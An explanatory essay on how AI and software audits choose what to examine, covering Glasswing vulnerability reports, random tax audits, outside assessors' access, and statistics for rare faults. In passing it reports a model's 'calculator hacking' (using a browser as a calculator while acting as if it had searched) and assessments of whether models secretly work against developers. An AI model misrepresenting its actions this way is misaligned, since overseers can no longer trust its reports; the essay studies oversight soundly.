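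Repair is slow as well. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12% by November, which suggests the deadlines were part of the explanation.

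Companies repair their own code much faster. Anthropic's customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes most of the difference to customers fixing their own software. OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes how the company assigned more than 250 people to find, verify and fix flaws in its own systems. A break-in would have harmed these companies directly, so they had a much stronger incentive to act.

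### The dispute over the November figures

The security company VulnCheck sees the same data as evidence of failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that just 217 of the 37,966 findings (0.6%) are marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It adds that the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in two months, while the total grew by nearly 12,000.

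That comparison is too harsh. VulnCheck calls all 37,966 "reported", but Anthropic lists them as candidates and had reported only 5,087 to anyone who could fix them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the dashboard also counts 629 patched flaws, including those whose maintainers never replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low, because it found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and flaws usually have a fix before they are listed there. A fairer figure for repairs is 629 out of 5,087, or 12%.

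VulnCheck also wrongly takes the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates are not evidence of what outsiders have found.

Anthropic's figures show that it wasted some maintainers' time. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that had asked for them. The November dashboard lists 3,225, because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. Maintainers may therefore have received more than 1,500 duplicate or withdrawn reports. Removing those reports from the total also makes the 12% repair rate look slightly better.

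VulnCheck's criticism of the 94.2% validity rate is stronger. The rate covers only the 17% of findings that people have assessed, and Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first, so the rest may be less reliable. A flaw also counts as valid even if somebody else had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, users can't normally reach the faulty code. A security firm and a maintainer can disagree about whether such a flaw needed a report even when they agree on the facts.

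Anthropic sent the curl project 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that Stenberg had dealt with by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still needed a decision, by VulnCheck's count. This small sample from one well-examined project can't give an error rate for other projects, but it shows how much checking a maintainer may have to do when nobody else has done it first.

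Inflated severity ratings add to the work. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. People who can't read every report need the ratings to decide where to start, and the ratings are of little help when nine in ten findings are rated high or critical.

Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, as Cornelißen notes, and Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that finds flaws and checks each one before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That is far better than 12%, but the service covers only 15 projects.

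### Sending reports unchecked, or checking them first

Anthropic and GitHub have tried opposite approaches to the backlog. In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends a model's reports, without human review, to projects that sign up. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *OSS Scanner* that this solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have time to triage the reports themselves.

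The service lets maintainers learn about serious flaws sooner, and joining is voluntary. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* limits it to established projects that are critical to infrastructure and security, and describes it as meant for those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A neglected project with one tired maintainer would meet neither condition. Searching now costs less for everyone, but the free searches still go mainly to software that many people depend on.

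*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, checked thousands of raw AI findings and reduced them to 99 private reports for six projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and proposed a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project.

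By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. A maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick said just reading and understanding a security report had usually taken half an hour to an hour, and the checked reports made the work much quicker.

The pilot's success rate is not directly comparable with Glasswing's 12%, because the two may count fixes differently. Anthropic describes its 629 patches as released on its dashboard, but in its glossary it defines a patch only as having "landed", which may mean that it is in the code but not yet in a version people can install. Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had reached an official release. If Glasswing's figure counts only released patches, the comparable figure for the pilot is 14%, close to Glasswing's. The pilot's six projects may also have been better prepared than most, since they had received money from a GitHub security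 fund and their software has a combined total of more than 20 billion downloads a month.

Even so, the pilot shows that a few skilled people can spare maintainers a great deal of work. It is less clear that the method could work on a larger scale. Private reports of flaws on GitHub have reached a record level, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026). A maintainer of Netty, a networking library that took part in the pilot, said that the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and fixing them depends on how much time the maintainers have.

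### Who would check ten thousand strange answers?

A developer that used AI to search for obscure errors in its chatbot could easily create a similar backlog. If one model wrote a million questions about animal medicine and another marked 10,000 of the chatbot's answers as suspicious, a vet who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, to read them all. The developer probably employs none of the few dozen people who could judge the answers about this chameleon.

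Human review was the bottleneck in Project Glasswing, and a wrong dose is harder to recognise than a security flaw. Another model could settle many cases cheaply by comparing the chatbot's answers with a drug handbook. But this would help least with species missing from the handbook, for which the chatbot is most likely to have given a dose meant for another species.

If reviewers started with the reports that looked most serious, as Anthropic's partners do, they would read those about human medicine first, then those about dogs and cats. The chameleon report could stay near the bottom of the list indefinitely. That may be the right order, but a wider search can then find an obscure error without making it any more likely to be corrected.

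A large AI company should find it easier than a volunteer to repair faults, because it has paid engineers and can update a chatbot that runs on its own computers for every user at once. Companies patched their own software quickly, which suggests that they can move fast when they want to. When a fault harms only a few outsiders, the harder problem is giving the company a reason to fix it.

The vet could make the report much quicker to check by including the exact question, the correct dose with a published source, and how often the chatbot got it wrong. Someone with no knowledge of reptiles could then confirm the error in a few minutes. Of the four programmes in the first table, only OpenAI's safety bounty might pay for that work, and only at the company's discretion.

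## How do auditors choose what to examine, and what does random selection add?

Auditors can rarely examine everything. Most select by expected risk, which means they look first where they estimate faults are most likely or most harmful. They can also select what to examine at random.

Auditors who select by risk find serious faults faster if their risk estimates are good. Someone with a week to test a medical chatbot should spend more of it on questions about insulin than on questions about hymn tunes. But risk estimates come largely from known faults, which are mostly in areas people have already examined. Auditors who select at random spend much of their time on behaviours that turn out to be fine, but they can examine behaviours they had no reason to consider. Random selection also shows how common faults are across everything that could have been drawn.

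### How past finds can mislead

Suppose a developer checks a chatbot's answers about tax and beekeeping. The chatbot gives 10,000 answers a year on each subject, and 5% are wrong, so there are 500 faults in each. The developer expects more trouble in tax, so it checks 900 answers there and 100 in beekeeping. Testers pick the answers at random within each subject and recognise every fault they see. On average, they find 45 faults in tax and five in beekeeping.

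The next year, the developer divides its 1,000 checks in proportion to those finds. Since 90% of them were in tax, tax gets 900 checks again. The split can stay near 90 to 10 for as long as the developer uses this rule, and each year's results will seem to confirm its original guess.

The rule does worse when error rates really do differ slightly. If 6% of the tax answers were wrong instead of 5%, applying the rule ten times would give tax about 98% of the checks, even though tax would contain only 55% of the faults.

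*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) mathematically analyses this kind of loop in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police officers. In its model, an urn contains red balls for the crimes recorded in one neighbourhood and black balls for those recorded in another. Each day someone draws a ball, and its colour determines which neighbourhood the officer visits. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

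When the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, whose probabilities depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. An urn that began with 45 red balls and five black ones would probably settle within about four percentage points of 90% red, and the officer would never learn that the crime rates were the same. When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second neighbourhood, although it has 52% of the crime.

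Residents can report a crime wherever the police happen to be, and Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. Their simulation used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and divided patrols between the area with the most recorded incidents and the next one. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model sent all of them there when it used only what officers discovered. Adding residents' reports brought the split closer to the right figure but did not fully correct it.

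That simulation assumed that residents report crime at its true rate. Complaints about chatbots are a poorer guide, since many errors go unnoticed. But AI developers, unlike the officer in the model, can fix the faults they find, so a heavily checked domain should improve and produce fewer finds, which would move some checks elsewhere. Developers can also decide where to look by consulting experts or considering how much harm a fault would do, and the proof doesn't apply to a developer who uses more than past finds.

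### Weighting each find by its chance of selection

The developer in the example can correct its figures without more checks. Each tax answer had a 900 in 10,000 chance of selection, or 0.09, and each beekeeping answer had a 0.01 chance. Dividing the faults found by these chances gives estimates of 45/0.09 = 500 faults in tax and 5/0.01 = 500 in beekeeping. Each fault found in beekeeping represents 100 faults, and each one found in tax represents about 11. If the developer divides its checks in proportion to the estimated faults, each domain gets half.

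Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper on surveys in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others. Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards finds instead of weighting them. If police go to one area 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the chatbot example, that would leave an average of 4.5 finds in each domain. With this change, the simulated patrols moved to about the right split between the two areas.

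The correction works only if testers know each answer's chance of selection, which they usually don't if they picked the answers because they looked suspicious. It also can't make a small sample precise. Testers could easily have found three faults in beekeeping by chance, or eight, and the estimate would then have been 300 or 800. The correction can't be applied at all to anything that had no chance of selection, which includes most low-salience behaviours, because it would mean dividing by zero.

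The value of random selection also depends on what auditors sample from. A random sample of conversations would almost never include one about the chameleon's painkiller. But suppose an auditor drew 100 species each year from a list of 2,000 animal species and asked about common drugs for each. The chameleon would have a 5% chance of selection every year, so the auditor would reach it after 20 years on average. That is slow, but far better than searching through a billion conversations. The auditor would never reach a species missing from the list.

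### What random tax audits have found

Tax authorities have decades of experience with both methods. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims many of its audits at people it suspects of owing more, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of tax returns. The first sample, for the 2001 tax year, contained about 46,000 returns.

The IRS started the programme partly because its targeting was getting out of date. It had last measured how well people complied with tax law using returns from 1988. According to *Tax Administration* (2002), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, the IRS worried that it was getting worse at choosing which returns to audit. Bad targeting also meant unnecessary audits of people who had paid correctly. The random audits were meant to improve the targeted ones, and the IRS still uses their results to update the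 models it uses to choose whom to audit.

Accounting Today reported that the IRS sampled high-income returns at a higher rate so that it could draw valid conclusions about that group. Each of these returns therefore has to count for less than other returns in the national totals, just as each tax find counts for less than a beekeeping find in the chatbot example.

Random audits can show how common errors are among all taxpayers, including those whose returns don't look suspicious. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports the results for 2014 to 2016. People misreported about 1% of their income when someone else, such as an employer, also reported most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there was little or no such reporting. Among sole proprietors, who run a business alone without incorporating it, 65% reported too little business income, by $13,500 on average, and 7.5% reported too much. An auditor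 looking for unpaid tax has little reason to look for people who reported too much.

The audits also showed why a tax return can be a poor guide to which returns need checking. About 1.9 million people a year reported a loss or no income at all. Examiners audited a random sample of them and found that 37% belonged in a higher income group, sometimes a much higher one. An auditor who chose returns by reported income would have put these people in the wrong group, because the misreporting hid the income that would have drawn attention.

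### Why random audits are unpopular

Random audits are expensive and intrusive. Laffie reports in *National Research Program* that examiners chose nearly 90% of the first 46,007 cases for face-to-face audits, although the IRS had hoped to use less intrusive methods for more of them. Examiners accepted only 5.5% of the returns as accurate without an audit. An earlier programme of random audits ended amid cost overruns and complaints about intrusiveness.

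The samples have since become much smaller, which the IRS attributes to declining resources:

| Tax year | Returns in the random audit programme |
|---|---|
| 2001 | about 45,000 |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000, half chosen by the old method and half by a new one |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

Smaller samples make the estimates less certain, especially for small groups of taxpayers. The results also arrive slowly. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. If an AI developer's results took six years, they would describe a model that few people still used.

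Random selection can also look suspicious when it picks politically prominent people. The IRS's National Research Program audited two former senior FBI officials whom President Trump had often attacked. In *Improving the IRS National Research Program*, Steuerle thought this would probably turn out to be a coincidence, but used the attention to argue that such intense audits needed reform. An inspector general later found the selection process flawed but not politically motivated, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka (2022). An auditor who wants people to trust a random draw needs to keep a record that lets others check it.

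The objection that random audits are intrusive is weaker for AI. A random tax audit can take a lot of an honest person's time, whereas asking a chatbot an extra question about beekeeping burdens only whoever has to judge the answer. Random checks of real conversations are more intrusive than test questions.

### A random draw still needs a good examiner

Examiners also miss things. The IRS adjusts for this by estimating how much unreported income the best imaginable examiner would have found. The adjustment raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, examiners miss nearly half of the underreported tax even on the returns they examine.

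The IRS admits that the adjustment is uncertain. It compares examiners with one another, so it can't account for problems that all of them miss. In a trial, the IRS gave returns from very wealthy people both to the usual examiners and to specialists in wealthy taxpayers. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. Similarly, if a random draw picked the chameleon question but the answer went to a vet who treats only dogs and cats, the vet could easily miss the wrong dose.

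The IRS now mixes random and targeted selection within the programme. For 2021, it first drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that an AI model had helped to define. Every return had some chance of selection, but the IRS designed the groups to pick up more returns that might reveal kinds of error that were new or had not been seen recently. It then chose another 2,500 from the remaining returns, favouring those where an audit was likely to change the tax bill substantially.

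This is a sensible way to look for unfamiliar faults while still checking for serious known ones, but it isn't yet clear how well it works. GAO found that the IRS had dropped its old method after 2019 without a plan for evaluating the new one. The new sample also includes fewer than 500 returns a year that claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, down from more than 2,500, so the IRS may learn more about wealthy taxpayers and less about poorer ones.

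### Coverage in open-source code and academic audits

Few fields have anything like the tax programme, but researchers have measured how much auditors cover in some of them. Modern programs rely on dependencies, which are code that other people maintain and regularly update. In *Are Your Dependencies Code Reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2023) examined the ten latest updates to each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four public collections of code to see whether a second person had reviewed the changes before release. Just over half of the updates had only partial review, and only 9% of the packages had full review for every update in the sample.

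Updates tended to have either very high or very low coverage, so an average would hide many that almost nobody had checked. The study measured only the most popular packages, and less popular ones may well have fewer reviewers.

Academic audits of algorithms have a different gap. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems such as search engines and online advertising. Google received the most attention, and most of the audits looked for discrimination or distortion, such as search results that favour one political side. Bandy called for more work on Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn, and on discrimination against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. A later review, *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), found that audits of online platforms concentrated heavily on Western countries, particularly the United States, and on data in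 English.

Researchers have good reasons for some of these choices. Google affects billions of people, and an English-speaking team can check English results more reliably. But nobody can compare how well platforms work in different languages by counting the problems found in each, because the audits were not a random sample and their chances of selection are unknown, so nobody can correct for them.

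### Who sets the questions for AI auditors?

Until recently, outside assessors of advanced AI often worked on narrow questions under tight restrictions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the text.

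On the forum LessWrong, Buck distinguishes between assessors who run tests to produce new facts and those who analyse other people's evidence. METR's May review mainly did the latter. Such a review can expose a weak argument, as METR's did, but it is unlikely to discover a behaviour that nobody has tested for.

Anthropic announced much broader access in October 2026. It gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what METR publishes.

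The first major result addressed one question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

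When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the missing material. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December, White (2026) explains that the material could help other companies develop AI faster, and accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. That is a reasonable concern about research methods, but it wouldn't justify hiding an ordinary fault, such as a wrong dose for a chameleon, which involves no trade secret. Secrecy matters more if it also covers the list of what a company has tested, because outsiders then can't tell which subjects still need attention.

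OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 divide the work among four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several of them, and Transluce has published its own terms. One agreement concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

| Assessor | What it examines | Freedom to choose questions |
|---|---|---|
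| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Tests four claims set in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Can request more access, but OpenAI decides |

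The agreements also limit what the assessors may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

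These terms followed a dispute over who controls what outside evaluators can publish. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared losing trade secrets. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as an employee. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, which would show readers some of what it could not examine.

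METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to allowing an open search. It covers failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and METR can change its plans as it learns more. But OpenAI and METR agreed beforehand to study one training run and to look for misaligned behaviour, so an innocent mistake about reptile medicine would probably be outside the assessment.

Some assessors prefer to start from a developer's claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims about loss of control. This gives assessors and developers a clear question and makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome answer as irrelevant. But it leaves out any behaviour the developer has made no claim about, such as whether its chatbot gives the right painkiller dose for a reptile.

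None of the terms described above sets aside time for randomly chosen questions. METR's freedom within the training run and Transluce's right to ask for more access leave some room for unplanned work, but both organisations have urgent questions to answer first. Even a generous allowance would be small at present staffing levels. If METR had kept a tenth of its eleven-week study at Anthropic for random checks, that would have amounted to less than three weeks of one person's work.

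## What can a clean result say about a behaviour nobody looked for?

A clean result means the behaviour never appeared in the test. Either the system doesn't have the behaviour or the test was too small to bring it out, and the result alone can't show which. Probability theory can show how often a test of a given size would miss a behaviour that occurs at a given rate.

### The chance of missing a fault

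The elicitation rate, q, is the probability that one run of a test brings out the behaviour. One run therefore misses it with probability 1 − q. If the runs are independent, so that one outcome doesn't affect another, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a behaviour with an elicitation rate of 1%, 100 runs would all miss it about 37% of the time.

The next table shows the chance of a clean result when the fault is present. The smallest test has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench.

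| How often the fault occurs | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

After a clean result, testers can also use the formula in reverse to find the elicitation rate that would have produced one only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If something never happens in n independent tests, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean run of AdvBench therefore puts the failure rate on prompts of that kind below about 0.6%, or 1 in 170.

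Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or whose own operations had not yet gone badly wrong. A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 6%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a test of that size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the rate is below 3/n, because that likelihood also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test.

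The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose a chatbot makes no mistakes on 3,000 questions about insulin and none on 30 questions about hymn tunes. The upper limits on its error rates are 0.1% and about 10%. A developer who treated these as estimates would conclude that the chatbot makes mistakes 100 times as often on hymn tunes, when the limits differ only because it was asked fewer questions about them.

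### A fault in a small domain

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a chatbot's queries is about reptile medicine, and the chatbot answers 5% of those wrongly. Those wrong answers make up 5 in 10 million of all its answers. If the chatbot handles a billion queries a day, 10,000 of them are about reptile medicine and it answers 500 of those wrongly.

The developer tests the chatbot on 100,000 prompts that resemble real usage. On average, only one of them is about reptile medicine, and the chatbot will probably answer it correctly. The chance of finding at least one of these errors is about 5%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 6 million prompts.

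A tester who knew to ask about reptile medicine would need only about 60 prompts, because each would have a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. Knowing where to look therefore reduces the number of prompts needed by a factor of 100,000, because only one in 100,000 queries is about reptile medicine.

The developer's clean result is still valid evidence that the rate of such errors is below 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three. But at a billion queries a day, that limit allows up to 30,000 errors, far more than the 500 in reptile medicine. If 20 domains of the same size had the same problem, the test would still have a 37% chance of missing all of them.

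The 60 prompts would probably reveal some error in reptile medicine, but not necessarily an error in the chameleon's painkiller dose. The tester would have to narrow the questions to the species and the drug to find that.

### How far should a clean result change someone's mind?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean result should shift a person's opinion. The measure compares two possible failure rates, a worrying one, p₁, and an acceptable one, p₀. It divides the probability of a clean result under the first by its probability under the second:

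likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means a clean result was equally likely under either rate, so it is no evidence. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. A person updates their opinion by multiplying the odds they gave the worrying rate by the ratio.

For example, suppose a test has 520 prompts, the worrying failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. A clean result is then 0.77 times as likely at the worrying rate as at the acceptable one, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the worrying one only from 50% to 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07 and the probability would fall from 50% to 7%. Kaur uses such figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Benchmarks are informative about common failures but provide little evidence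 about rare ones.

Kaur then asks how rare a failure can be before a clean result stops being useful, even from the largest test a developer could reasonably run, which the paper takes to be 100,000 independent prompts. If a useful result must at least halve the odds of the worrying rate, and the acceptable rate is again half the worrying one, a clean result from that test is useful only if the worrying rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000.

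The reptile errors are almost 30 times rarer than that. A clean result on 100,000 ordinary prompts would lower the probability that the errors occur at the worrying rate from 50% to only 49.4%, while a clean result on 60 prompts about reptile medicine would lower it to 17%.

These figures depend on which two rates a person compares. Kaur uses a halving because it is the improvement safety reports most often claim. Someone who wants to know whether a fault exists at all would set the acceptable rate to zero, which makes the same clean result stronger evidence. The boundary for 100,000 prompts would drop to 0.7 in 100,000, and the 60 reptile questions would lower the probability to about 4%.

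The method also assumes that the prompts are independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Benchmark makers may write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely. Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

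A third assumption is that the rule for what counts as a failure stays fixed. A stricter judge would count more answers as failures, which raises the failure rate and can make failures in a category common enough for a feasible test to detect.

The same formula works for red-teaming if the two failure rates are replaced by the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If those are 90% and 10%, a single unsuccessful campaign has a ratio of one ninth, which is much stronger evidence than a clean run of AdvBench gives about a rare failure. But a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. Someone also has to measure the 90% on a model known to have the fault. Kaur found that developers almost never report such a figure, and it can't be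 measured for a behaviour that nobody has named, because no model is known to have it.

### OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit of about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT's output from the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. The audit looked for kinds of misaligned behaviour outside the 20 categories the team already tracked, and found none. If the audit's assumptions hold, no new kind of misalignment was more common than the team's stated threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000.

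The rule of three would have given a limit of about 4 in a million. The team's limit is nearly seven times higher for two reasons. The team assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples of it. They also allowed for as many as ten new behaviours, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them.

Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit would never miss a behaviour with ten examples. The main evidence comes from an earlier model, GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. When the team ran the audit on a simulation of that model's release, the audit detected this "calculator hacking". That is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is one case of a relatively common behaviour.

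The reptile errors would be nearly 60 times too rare for the audit's limit to apply to them. They would probably not count as a new kind of behaviour either, because "fabricated facts" is already one of the 20 categories. GPT-5.2 produced about 268 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, and the reptile errors would add 0.05 to that figure.

The sample would leave out some vets because it excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface. A vet who uploads a patient's record or relies on veterinary scribe software could encounter errors that the audit could not have detected.

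### Estimating what remains unseen

Another method, Good–Turing estimation, uses the number of kinds of behaviour that appeared exactly once in a test to estimate how much the test missed.

Suppose a tester has examined 1,000 answers and wants to know the chance that the next one will show a new kind of fault. The tester can treat any of the 1,000 as the last one examined. That answer would have shown a new kind of fault only if no other answer in the sample had the same kind. The share of answers with a kind of fault found in no other answer is therefore a good estimate of the chance.

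In a worked example, 1,000 answers contain 12 kinds of fault. Three kinds appear many times, three appear twice and six appear once. The estimated chance that the next answer contains a new kind of fault is 6/1,000, or 0.6%.

A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, estimates how many kinds remain unseen. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by double the number seen twice, which gives 36/6, or about six more kinds. The tester has therefore found roughly two thirds of the kinds, but still doesn't know what the rest are or where to look for them.

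Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and Böhme (2018) brought them to software testing in *STADS*. In one example, a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of automatically generated inputs, tested a widely used image library for a week. Böhme treated each path an input could take through the code as a species.

After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without causing a crash. There were 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Any crash would count as a new path, so the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would crash the program. After 24 hours it had fallen to less than 1 in a million.

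For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a much tighter limit of about 5 in 100 million. That limit assumes independent inputs, and these weren't quite independent because this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting results. Good–Turing estimation covers every new path, not just crashes, so it includes any that matter for a reason nobody has thought of. It therefore suits low-salience behaviours better.

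Estimates of how many paths remained were less reliable in this example. The Chao1 formula put the total at about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. Anyone who had stopped at 24 hours, when the display showed 98% coverage, would have expected to miss about 100 paths, but the fuzzer went on to find roughly 300 more.

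The method is harder to apply to a chatbot because somebody has to decide which faults are of the same kind. Software can automatically check whether two inputs took the same path through the code. But if the six one-offs in the worked case included a wrong dose for a chameleon and another for a gecko, the tester could count them as two kinds or as one kind that appeared twice. Counting them as one kind would lower the estimate from 0.6% to 0.4% without any change in the chatbot.

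### Forecasting failures from near misses

Good–Turing estimation works only if testing has already turned up some faults. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast a specific fault that hasn't yet appeared in testing. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one once. Testers who ask each question once will probably see only safe answers. But some questions come much closer to failure than others, and the method uses the closest ones to predict what will happen when people ask far more questions. It has five steps:

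1. Collect a set of test questions, say 1,000, of the same sort that people will ask after release.
2. For each question, estimate the probability p that a single answer shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier questions.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the top question and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Fit a straight line.
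5. Extend the line to a rarer question, such as the riskiest 1 in 100,000, and convert its score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set. For many kinds of data, the extremes approach the Gumbel distribution, which appears as a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect this pattern in language models, but their main argument is that the pattern fits the results.

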